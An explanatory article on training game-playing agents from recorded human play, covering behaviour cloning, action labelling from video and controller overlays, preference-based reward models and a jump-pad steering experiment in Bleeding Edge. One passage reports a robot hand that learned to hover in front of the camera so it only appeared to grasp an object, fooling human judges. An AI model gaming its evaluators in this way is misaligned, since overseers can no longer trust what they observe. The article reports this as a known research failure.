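# Recorded human play as a training signal for aligning agents: game logs, live streams and brain recordings

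## What would it mean to align an agent with recordings of people playing?

People who play video games leave records such as button presses, video of the screen, live streams with viewers' comments and, in some laboratories, recordings of eye movements and brain activity. Researchers use these records to train agents, which are programs that observe an environment and choose actions in it. Games suit this work because the software can log every move and a bad agent does little harm. An agent can learn a good deal from these records about how people act, but it is less clear how much it can learn about what they want.

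Suppose a game designer has years of recorded matches from an online team game and wants a teammate bot that players would choose to play with. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar real case, in which an agent was trained on 8,788 matches of *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four console game from 2020. The matches took place from September 2020 to October 2022 and provided 9,875 hours of individual play, with the image on the player's screen matched to the player's controller inputs ten times a second. The games company Krafton has also put a voice-enabled teammate bot, PUBG Ally, into live play with the public. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim discusses it in *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), a talk at the AI and Games Conference.

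The designer's bot needs a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an agent's actions based on what it observes. A trajectory is a stretch of play written out as a sequence of observations and actions. A reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to increase that number. Many games already provide a reward in the form of points or wins, but no game provides one for being pleasant to play with.

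So "aligned with human preferences" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the score. Here, an agent is aligned to the extent that the people who play with it would choose it over the alternatives, knowing how each behaves, and would stand by that choice after thinking it over. These people may not be the ones in the recordings, and they may disagree with the designer. Jelley and colleagues used a designer's preference. Players in *Bleeding Edge* start on an island with three jump pads, and the researchers imagined a designer who wanted the agent to use a particular one. They ranked the agent's attempts with a fixed rule, so the experiment tested the training method but didn't measure anyone's actual preference.

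A team's score is some evidence of which AI teammate people prefer, but not enough to justify the simpler approach of training the bot to win and assuming players will like it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people catch moving targets alongside two AI teammates in turn and then pick the one they preferred. When targets were scarce, teams scored highest with an agent that ignored what its human partner was chasing, but people chose that agent in only 20% of its pairings. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) studied the cooperative card game Hanabi in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* and found only a weak correlation between a team's final score and people's ratings of the AI as a teammate (r = 0.20, excluding a bot that played at random). But in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention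 of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AI partners, and 72.7% of them ranked the highest-scoring one first.

### Three uses of a record

The designer could have the bot copy the recorded players. In behaviour cloning, a network is trained to predict the action a person took from the observation at each moment. Each human trajectory serves as a demonstration, and training uses no reward. The resulting agent blends the behaviour of everyone in the archive, including, as Jelley and colleagues note, novices and malicious players. Their cloned agent headed for all three jump pads and favoured the middle one, much as the players had.

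A second use of the recordings is as evidence of what the players wanted. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher looks for a reward under which the recorded play would have been a good choice, then trains an agent on that reward. A reward can still apply in places where the recorded actions make no sense. A bot trained to copy the players may learn to turn left at a certain bridge, which doesn't help on a map with no bridge, but a reward for staying near injured teammates still applies there. Arora and Doshi (2018) define the method as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which assumes that the behaviour reflects those preferences. Even when it does, many different rewards fit the same play.

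The third use is as feedback on what an agent did, so people's reactions to the bot matter more than their own play. Some feedback is explicit, as when a person watches two clips and picks the better one. Implicit feedback is any reaction people give without being asked to judge, such as an annoyed chat message or a change in brain activity. Researchers can use either kind to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward implied by people's judgments. An archive of matches between humans contains no feedback on the designer's bot, which did not exist yet, and at best contains players' reactions to one another.

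The three uses are more alike mathematically than their descriptions suggest. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. A person who chooses this way is usually called Boltzmann-rational. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same model. Demonstrations and comparisons differ in the set of options. A person comparing two clips sees both, while a player giving a demonstration is in theory choosing among all possible trajectories, which nobody has listed. If the researcher assumes that a player rejected a side route the player had never discovered, the inferred reward will be wrong.

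Copying is the oldest of these ideas. Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle in 1989, and in 1992 Claude Sammut and colleagues published a program that had learned to fly a simulated aircraft from logs of people flying it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem of inferring a reward from behavior, and identified its key difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoided part of this difficulty. Its agent could perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if the method never recovered that reward. This is more useful for building a bot as good as the recorded players than for learning what those players valued. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and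 colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons of short clips were enough to train deep neural networks, and Jelley and colleagues used a version of this method.

### Learning from comparisons

The step from choices to rewards rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as r(A) increases relative to r(B). Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

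When targets were scarce in the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, 82% of people preferred a considerate agent, which left alone the targets they were chasing, to one that ignored them. Solving the formula for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52. A third agent, which kept to the half of the field away from the human, was preferred to the ignoring agent by 76%, a gap of about 1.15. Subtracting the two gaps predicts that people would prefer the considerate agent to the half-field agent 59% of the time, and in the experiment they did so 57% of the time. The same calculation is much less accurate for an agent that paused before each new target, predicting 55% where the experiment found 77%. With roughly 29 people per pairing, chance could explain the error, or one number per teammate may be too simple a summary of what people like.

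The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank one bot above another even when players would rather have neither.

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted and trained on the reward that the model currently predicted. The system picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The system also adjusted the reward model to make the person's answers likely under the formula, assuming that 10% of answers were random. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to those that trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced more uneven results. The most persuasive demonstration was training a simulated one-legged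 robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and that a reward the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip.

Two of the failures matter for anyone working from recordings. In one task, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the judges approved because they could see only what the clip showed. The other failure appeared when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. As the agent changed, it reached situations that the early judgments did not cover. An archive of old matches has the same weakness,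 since the people recorded in it can't judge what a new bot does.

Researchers also combine these uses. Jelley and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate the players, then trained it on comparisons. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Borja Ibarz and colleagues included human demonstrations in the comparisons themselves in 2018, assuming that people would always prefer the human trajectory. That assumption is reasonable when a skilled player is compared with a half-trained agent, but much weaker for a teammate bot, because people may not want a teammate who plays the way they do.

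### What each kind of record holds

A preference signal is any data that is evidence of which of two behaviours a person would prefer. By that standard, nearly every recording contains some signal, but the kinds of recording differ a lot in what they leave out.

| Record | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Game log with actions | The state of the game and the player's inputs, moment by moment | The player's reasons, the options the player noticed, and any opinion of teammates |
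| Video alone | What appeared on the screen | The inputs, which researchers have to infer |
| Live stream with chat | The screen, often the streamer's face and voice, and viewers' messages | Which moment a message refers to, and the views of people who never type |
| Gaze | Where the player looked, and for how long | Whether the player liked, feared or merely noticed the thing |
| EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) | Fast responses, including the error-related potential that follows when a person notices an error | Precise location in the brain, and what the person would have preferred |
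| fMRI (changes in blood oxygen across the brain) | Which regions became more active | Fast timing, since blood flow lags by seconds, and play under ordinary conditions, since the player lies in a scanner |

Game logs are the most detailed record of what players do, but they contain almost nothing about how players evaluate it. Brain recordings come closer to capturing evaluation, but they require a decoder, which is a classifier that estimates a mental response from the signal. The decoder must first be trained on cases where the response is already known.

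### What people do, like and would approve

Suppose the designer releases a bot and counts how often players start another match with it. Economists would call the result a revealed preference because it is inferred from players' choices, whereas a stated preference comes from asking them, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains. Play time is another easy measure of revealed preference. Players of *PUBG: Battlegrounds* spent about 50% more time in the game after it introduced AI opponents, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). The researchers think the bots gave newer players confidence, which would count in the bots' favour. The extra hours alone can't confirm this, because people also spend more time on games they find hard to stop playing.

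Researchers usually measure liking, or how a person finds the experience, by asking players. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a study of AI companions in the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, in which 24 regular players said which way of playing they enjoyed most and, separately, which helped them most to win. Siu and colleagues likewise asked people which bot they preferred playing with and which was better at Hanabi. A match log would not separate what people liked from what they thought worked best.

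Game logs are an even poorer guide to what a person would approve on reflection. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that revealed preferences have much authority over what an AI system should do. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some want to see others fail, and people who have gone without learn to lower their expectations. All three problems have clear counterparts in online games. For example, a player used to abusive teammates may happily settle for a poor bot because it is silent. As one alternative, Gabriel considers following the preferences a person would have if rational and informed. That requires correcting the observed choices by some standard from outside the data, and it still doesn't rule out malicious wishes.

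Players may also have no preference to record until someone asks them about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting. Few players have ever had to decide what they want from an artificial teammate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even carefully considered preferences are only proxies for the values and reasons behind them.

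Asking people what they want can also be unreliable. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they struggled to put those preferences into words. Many also misjudged which method served them better. The advantage of choices over instructions is the best argument for expecting something useful from the designer's archive. But the experiment used choices to convey people's preferences, whereas the players in the archive were mostly trying to win a match. Their choices are therefore only indirect evidence of what they want from a teammate.

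## How is a gameplay recording turned into training data?

Behaviour cloning requires a record of what the player saw and did at every moment of play. Most recorded play exists only as video, which usually shows what the player saw but not what they did. A viewer can see a character jump but can't tell how long the player held the button or how far they pushed the stick. The record of what a player did at a given video frame is called an action label. The designer with an archive of matches already has these labels because the game logged everyone's inputs, but anyone who starts from internet videos has to get them some other way.

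### Recording the inputs as people play

A few games, such as chess, Go and StarCraft, come with many labels because online platforms hold large collections of recorded moves (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). Replays are another source. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) lists EgoCS-400K, which has more than 10,000 hours of first-person video from replays of professional Counter-Strike matches.

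For most other games, researchers pay people to play with recording software running. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave contractors a modified copy of Minecraft that saved the picture at every game step to a video file and the inputs to a text file. The contractors earned $20 an hour, and about 4,500 hours of play cost around $90,000. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of play from experienced players of popular 3D games, with the keyboard and mouse inputs matched to 20 video frames a second. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, which asked players to say aloud what they were thinking and recorded their voices along with their screens and inputs.

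Direct recording gives the most trustworthy labels but is expensive. Baker and colleagues estimated that paying for enough labelled play to match the amount of free video they could find online would have cost millions of dollars.

### Guessing the inputs from the video

An inverse dynamics model is a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. If the inventory screen opens in a Minecraft video, the network can easily infer from the later frame that the player pressed E. A policy must predict the press before it happens, which depends on why the player might want the inventory. In symbols, the policy estimates p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) and the inverse dynamics model estimates p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), where a_t is the action at frame t, each o is a frame, and T is the last frame of the clip. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth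 as much data as behaviour cloning.

Researchers on the VPT project used an inverse dynamics model to label Minecraft videos in 2022. They trained the model on 1,962 hours of contractors' play. On contractor recordings kept out of training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly, and its estimates accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements (an R² of 0.97). A web search then produced about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos, but much of this was unsuitable because it showed the wrong game mode or had a webcam picture or channel logo over the game. Workers sorted 8,800 still images by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices filtered the videos down to about 70,000 hours. The model labelled these in windows of 128 frames, and the researchers kept only the labels for the middle 64, which had ample footage both before and after them. Later tests suggested that 100 hours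 of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough.

The 90.6% accuracy applies to contractors who all played with the same graphics settings. Accuracy may well be lower on the web videos, where nobody could check the labels because the players' keypresses are unknown. The team tried the method only in Minecraft, and a game with different controls and physics would presumably need its own labelled play.

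### Reading the controller off the screen

Some players show their inputs on screen with an input overlay, a picture of the controller in which buttons light up as the player presses them. The software first spread among speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and many other players now use it. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) gathered 71,000 hours of video with such overlays from 818 video makers and turned it into a labelled dataset covering more than 1,000 games. They then trained an agent, also called NitroGen, on the dataset.

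The software first finds the controller, which may be of any make, size or transparency. It takes 25 frames from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of common controllers, looking for distinctive shared points. A match counts only if at least 20 points line up after the software shifts, scales or skews the picture to fit. The software then crops the best-matching region from the video.

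Next, the cropped controller image goes to a segmentation network, which assigns each part of an image to a category. The network takes two consecutive frames and outputs whether each button is down and where each joystick sits on an 11-by-11 grid. To train it, the researchers generated eight million frames by running overlay software on top of game frames with random button presses and stick positions. They varied the overlay's transparency and size and the video compression. The labels were correct because the researchers had set the inputs themselves.

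In the last step, the researchers cut the videos into chunks and kept only those in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick in at least half of the timesteps. About 55% of the material passed, which left 40,000 hours. They also masked the controller picture in every video. Without the mask, the agent could have learned to copy the inputs shown in the picture, and it would then have failed in a live game, which has no such overlay.

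To check the labels, Magne and colleagues recorded six games with the true inputs logged alongside. The network's average accuracy on buttons was 0.96 per frame, and its average R² for joystick positions was 0.84. Joystick R² varied by controller, from 0.92 on the Xbox One pad to 0.77 on the PlayStation 5 pad. The button score probably overstates how well the network detects presses a little, because most buttons are unpressed most of the time, so a network that missed many presses could still be right on most frames.

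### Labels from clipping software

Clipping software runs on the player's machine and saves short stretches of play to share. Medal says it is the largest such service, and its sister company, General Intuition, trains AI models on the clips. Medal says its action labels describe what is happening, such as "Player moved forward", and are not raw key presses. The labels come from uploaded clips and controller overlays. Players can opt out.

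These labels are therefore different in kind from VPT's or NitroGen's. An agent has to output a key press or stick position, and "moved forward" leaves out how hard and for how long. Someone has to translate the description back into inputs before a policy can use it for control. Medal's announcement gives no error rate for the labels, so they are hard to compare with the alternatives.

General Intuition's chief executive, Pim de Witte, says that its models trained on billions of action-labelled videos, and that leading robotics models use less than 1% of the action data available to the company (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). The $220 million round, in September 2026, brought the total raised above $650 million. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has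 more than 17 million monthly players and names robotics and self-driving vehicles as the intended uses. (Takahashi dates an earlier $320 million round to June, while Mobilegamer.biz dates it to January.) Medal says that General Intuition has no interest in building games. General Intuition's investors are betting that clips teach machines to move through space, which has little to do with what players like.

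### Why raw recordings teach an agent to do nothing

Once every frame has a label, behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action the player took. A frame adds about 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. NitroGen uses a different formula, in which the network learns to turn random noise into the next 16 recorded actions, but the aim is still to reproduce what the player did. Every frame counts equally in the sum above, whether the player was winning the match or away from the game.

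Players spend much of their time doing nothing, which causes trouble when a model is trained to copy them. In the contractors' Minecraft play, the null action, with no key pressed and no mouse movement, made up 35% of all actions. Baker and colleagues found that early versions of their clone frequently chose it more than 95% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that actions persist. *Game-TARS* reports that over 90% of the actions in its recordings were the same as the one just before. A policy that repeats the previous action is therefore right on most frames without using the image. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means the policy relies on something that goes along with the right action but doesn't cause it, like a driving program that brakes because the brake light is already on. Repetition is especially harmful when the agent is standing still, because the picture hardly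 changes and nothing prompts it to start again. The person in the recording often started again for a reason that never appeared on the screen.

Another part of the explanation is how the policy picks keys. Baker and colleagues first had the network decide on each key separately. In their example of what goes wrong, half the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that treats the keys independently can at best give each of the four a probability of one half. It then has a (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, chance of pressing none of them, although no player in the data did nothing there. The team switched to having the network choose most of the keys together.

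They also deleted idle frames from the training data, and found that removing only runs of three or more worked slightly better than removing all of them. NitroGen's activity filter serves the same purpose. In *Game-TARS*, ByteDance's researchers argue that deletion distorts the record, since waiting is sometimes the right thing to do, so they kept the idle frames and gave repeated actions less weight. The k-th consecutive frame with the same action gets weight γ^(k−1), with γ set to one half. A key held for ten frames then counts about as much as two separate frames, and the frames where the player changes action make up more of the total weight.

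The objection is serious for a teammate bot. A player guarding an injured teammate may press almost no buttons for several seconds, so a filter that keeps only busy stretches could remove the patient behavior that the teammate valued.

### Errors in the labels

Labels can also be wrong, late or misleading. The first four problems in the table affect internet video, and the last two also affect purpose-made recordings.

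| Problem | Effect on the data | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay delay | The controller picture changes slightly after the press, so the label lands on a later frame | Magne and colleagues accepted it as noise |
| Parsing errors | The network misreads faint, small or blurred controllers | Magne and colleagues trained it on artificial overlays with those flaws |
| Stream graphics | Chat windows, subscribe prompts and progress trackers cover part of the game | Baker and colleagues filtered out such video; Magne and colleagues kept it |
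| Remapped buttons and different sensitivity settings | The same input has different effects for different players | ByteDance swapped keys at random, stated the new meanings in the instructions, and rescaled mouse movements |
| Recording lag | Logged inputs trail behind the picture | ByteDance tracked the cursor on the screen and moved each input back to its proper frame |
| Video compression | The agent learns from compressed pictures but plays from clean ones | Yue and colleagues added blur, noise and colour changes during training |

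Small timing errors can do disproportionate damage. If the label for a jump falls on a frame where the character is already in the air, the network learns to press jump only once the character is rising, so it never starts a jump in a live game. *Game-TARS* describes this as a policy degenerating into an inverse dynamics model. Leaving the overlay unmasked causes the same problem, because in both cases the frame reveals the action the network is supposed to predict.

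Small differences between the recorded images and those the bot sees in play also matter. Yue and colleagues had a policy that predicted recorded actions well but played badly. They traced the gap partly to video compression and partly to their own software, which shrank images with one function in training and another in play, though the results looked identical. A good score on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a bot will play well in a match.

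### What the trained agents can do

VPT's clone learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it was far less skilled than the contractors it learned from. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables (the workbench needed to make most other tools) per hour of play, compared with their 5.44. Further training on recordings of the first few minutes of a game helped. Baker and colleagues then set the agent the goal of obtaining a diamond pickaxe and used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way. The agent obtained the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute attempts, while people with the same goal succeeded in 12% of theirs. An agent that started reinforcement learning without the skills learned from recordings earned almost no reward.

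NitroGen attempted 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a place on the map, with no extra training for any of them. People judged whether it succeeded. Magne and colleagues report average completion rates between 37.9% and 61.5%, depending on the kind of game and task. The software froze each game while the agent computed its next moves, so these rates don't measure how well it plays in real time. The agent sees only one frame at a time and can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

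NitroGen's most widely quoted result is a relative gain of up to 52% on an unfamiliar game. The researchers trained NitroGen on everything except one 3D action role-playing game, then trained it further on 30 hours of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those 30 hours. NitroGen completed 73.3% of combat tasks and the other network 48.3%, which is the 52% gain. The relative gain was 25% on navigation but only 5% on tasks specific to that game. On a second held-out game, a top-down roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels), the average relative gain was 10%.

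In the roguelike, NitroGen completed 53.0% of tasks with 60 hours of that game, while the network without NitroGen's training on other games completed 57.8% with 120 hours. The extra 60 hours of the roguelike therefore helped more than the 40,000 hours of other games did. This is encouraging for the designer, whose archive is all from one game.

Game-TARS was trained on about 20,000 hours of play. Its training data, which also included general images and text, came to more than 500 billion tokens, the small units that such models split their input into. Its developers report about twice the success rate of the previous best agent on Minecraft tasks, and results close to those of human beginners on 3D browser games that were absent from its training data.

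Yue and colleagues studied how behaviour cloning improves with more data. For their largest network, with 1.2 billion parameters, the error in predicting key presses followed the formula

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of training data, D_c is a fitted constant, L∞ is a floor that more data can't lower, and α is about 0.23. Each doubling of the data therefore removes about 15% of the error above the floor. The floor exists at least partly because people do different things in the same situation.

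They also tested whether larger networks are less prone to causal confusion. They replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes, left the history of actions unchanged, and measured how much the prediction changed. If a policy merely repeated its past actions, its prediction would hardly change. Larger networks' predictions changed more, and so did those of networks trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small. This is good evidence that scale makes a clone's predictions depend more on the frames, although the test doesn't show whether they depend on the right part of the picture.

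One experiment shows that a good clone can still miss essential actions. In a maze in the shooter *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Yue and colleagues' agent consistently failed to press all three. Walking past a button differs from the recorded play in only a few frames, so the mistake adds little to the loss, even though it ruins the attempt. The success rate rose substantially when the researchers added the written instruction "press the red button", so the agent was able to press buttons but had not learned from copying that these ones mattered.

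### Recording bots to learn the game itself

Some projects don't need human players. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will appear on the screen after a given action. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA, a world model built by General Intuition, Epic Games and the French laboratory Kyutai. It imitates *Rocket League*, a game of football played with cars, and generates the views of all four players at once, at 20 frames a second.

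MIRA trained on 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches in which a publicly available bot called Nexto drove every car. Each match was recorded from four views, giving about 40,000 hours of video, as much as NitroGen's dataset. Unlike NitroGen's, the inputs did not have to be guessed, because the recording software logged each action three times: as the bot chose it, as a key press, and as the game used it. The team discarded any match with network lag or a recording fault.

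Bots are good enough here because a ball bounces the same way whoever hits it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the data show one bot's style instead of the range of human strategies, so MIRA may be less reliable in situations that only a clumsy or inventive person would create. Since no person took part in the matches, the recordings also can't contain anyone's preferences. The designer could train a bot in a simulator like this, but would still need another source for the bot's goals.

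### Skill, and some traces of preference

The results for VPT, NitroGen and Game-TARS all measure skill. Yue and colleagues also report a "human preference" evaluation, which their largest network won. The researchers served as the judges, comparing videos on how much the play resembled a person's and how far it got, without knowing which network had produced each one. Those are reasonable tests of a clone, but none of the judges had to play alongside it. Hu and colleagues also collected human preferences, but between versions of their simulator.

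A few of the datasets contain evidence closer to human preferences, though their makers used it for other purposes. Yue and colleagues had people watch a trained agent play and take the controls when it got stuck or behaved strangely. Each takeover implies a judgement that the agent was doing badly. The researchers did not use that judgement itself, because they trained on what the person did next and left the agent's own actions out of the loss. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data.

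The spoken thoughts used to train Game-TARS can include a player's reasons. But some players stopped playing while they talked, so many of their thoughts were paired with null actions. ByteDance's researchers later had the model write new thoughts, and kept only those that led it to the action the player had taken. This method selects for reasons that predict the next input. It would rarely keep a remark that a teammate was annoying, although the designer most needs to know this sort of thing.

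Medal's clips provide another kind of signal, because a player chose to save each one. Medal plans to learn from these choices so that its software can pick out clips automatically. The choices are evidence of what players find worth showing to their friends, which may be a spectacular crash as easily as a well-timed rescue. A bot trained to produce such moments could therefore be tiresome to play with, even if it is fun to watch.

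## Does an agent trained to copy players do what people want?

An agent trained to copy players learns much of what they could do, but copying gives it no way to choose among their different behaviors. It also makes mistakes that the players did not make, and these can compound during play. Researchers have corrected such faults with fairly little feedback. But in the most detailed experiments, the feedback came from a fixed rule or another program, so the results don't show whether people would want the corrected agent as a teammate.

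### Copying everyone at once

Suppose the designer's archive contains careful healers, reckless attackers and beginners who are still learning the controls. Behaviour cloning reaches its lowest loss when the policy reproduces all of them in proportion:

π(a | o) = Σ_k P(k | o) · π_k(a | o)

Here π_k(a | o) is the probability that a player of type k takes action a after observing o, and P(k | o) is the share of type k among the recorded players who observed o. If 60% of those players charged and 40% retreated, a perfect clone charges 60% of the time, regardless of what its teammates would prefer.

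The mix of players a clone imitates changes with the situation. Beginners get stuck in corners more often than experts do, so a clone in a corner will mostly act like a beginner. More data only makes the clone reproduce this mix more accurately. The designer could delete the matches of weak or unpleasant players, but someone would first have to decide who they were, and button presses alone aren't enough to decide that. NitroGen, which Magne and colleagues trained on more than 1,000 games, has an even wider range of players to reproduce.

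Some of the variety in how people play is worth keeping. Jelley and colleagues point out that players in *Bleeding Edge* may choose a jump pad according to where the opposing team is. Differences that look like personal taste may therefore partly be sensible responses to the match.

Written instructions are one way to select from the mixture. Yue and colleagues gave recorded play to a commercial vision-language model, a program that handles both images and text, and had it write instructions that could have led to that play. They then trained their clone on the play and the instructions, which is why it could respond to "press the red button" in the *Quake* maze. The clone follows only simple instructions that resemble those in its training data. The generated instructions are also guesses, since several intentions can fit the same stretch of play. The designer might use this method to get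 a bot to go to a particular gate, but would have a harder time making it pleasant to play with.

### Small errors add up

A recording mostly shows situations that people got themselves into. When an agent trained to copy them makes a small mistake, it ends up in a slightly unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another, a problem researchers call compounding error.

Suppose a clone acts ten times a second for ten seconds, with a 1% chance of going off course at each of the 100 steps. It would spend an average of one step off course if it always recovered by the next step, and about 37 if it never recovered. Over 20 seconds the averages are 2 and about 114, so doubling the length of the run roughly triples the time off course for a clone that can't recover.

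Jelley and colleagues trained one agent to play *Bleeding Edge* using only recordings in which players ran straight to a jump pad. When it missed the pad, it kept running into the wall behind it, because it had never seen that view and moving forward was the most common action in its data. An agent that had first trained on the whole archive sometimes turned round and went back to the pad. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it supports keeping clumsy play in the archive, since players who make mistakes also show how to recover from them.

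A well-known remedy, DAgger, has an expert say what to do in situations the clone reaches by itself. Yue and colleagues followed the same idea when they collected takeovers, in which a person took the controls from a struggling agent. The designer would need people to watch or play with the new bot to collect such corrections.

### Following the wrong cue

Clones also suffer from causal confusion, which leads some of them to keep repeating their last button press. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a network more information can make the problem worse. They added a small number showing the previous action to the corner of the screen in three Atari games, then trained identical networks on the same program-generated demonstrations, with or without the number. In Pong, the network that saw the number better predicted demonstrations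 it had not trained on, but scored worse when it played.

In a demonstration, the expert chose both the previous action and the next one, so the previous action is a good predictor of the next. Once the clone is in control, the previous action is its own, and if that action was a mistake, the clone is likely to repeat it.

De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's driving experiment in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. But when it drove the car itself, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

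De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then finding out which subset leads to good behaviour, either by asking an expert or by trying the versions in the game and comparing their rewards. Trying them out needs no further human help, but it does need a reward, which is missing for a teammate bot. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the repetition of past actions, which it calls the copycat problem, and its method works from recorded data alone.

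Yue and colleagues studied whether scale helps with the problem. Before testing their large game-playing networks, they built a toy driving task with five inputs: whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on, and three random values. Deeper networks learned faster to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. The simplest kind of network, a linear one, made no progress, even though a linear rule would have solved the task. In real games, the researchers could have prevented the network from copying its past actions by removing them from its input. They kept them because they made the clone play more like a person, holding an action for several frames before switching.

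Compounding error and causal confusion are both failures to copy the players accurately, and larger networks, more varied data and human corrections all reduce them. But even a perfect copy would reproduce the whole mixture of players' behaviour, so someone would still have to indicate which behaviour they prefer.

### Steering a clone to one jump pad

Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this by following the full sequence of steps companies use to train chatbots. Their agent started from one of four points on the *Bleeding Edge* launch island, about ten seconds' run from the three jump pads. It saw only the screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and remembered about three seconds of play. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached a pad.

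The researchers first trained an agent to copy 9,875 hours of recorded play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of 1,000 runs. The researchers think it failed so often mainly because the test differed from the recordings. Players had used thirteen characters with many different outfits, while the test always used the same character. The agent also began each run with an empty memory, whereas in the recordings it usually had earlier play to draw on.

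The second step was to train the clone further on 300 chosen recordings, 100 for each pad, all of successful runs with the test character. The agent now reached a pad in 89% of runs and split its runs more evenly between the three pads. A network trained only on the 300 recordings failed in about 20% of runs, compared with about 10% for the agent first trained on the archive.

To generate preferences, the researchers next had the agent play 2,400 runs and set aside 1,400 for testing. A fixed rule ranked runs that reached the wanted pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. Comparing every pair among the 1,000 training runs produced about 500,000 comparisons without human labelling. The researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model reused the agent's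 network, with new final layers that gave a whole run a single score. After training on only about 100 comparisons, it agreed with the rule on more than 90% of test pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

Reusing the agent's network was important. Another version of the reward model received a random scrambling of each image instead of the agent's own processing of it. For the right-hand pad, this version became less accurate with more comparisons, and eventually agreed with the rule only about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect it had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. Causal confusion can therefore affect reward models too. This is arguably worse than confusion in a clone, because training then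 pushes the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The last step was reinforcement learning. After each run, the reward model scored it, and training changed the network's weights θ in this direction:

r̂(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

r̂(τ) is the score of the run τ, and the gradient ∇_θ points in the direction that makes the chosen actions more likely. A high score therefore strengthens everything the agent did in that run. The agent played 9,600 runs, about a day of game time. When the left pad was the goal, it learned to go there consistently. When the goal was the right pad, which looked no harder to reach, its success rate stalled at around 40%.

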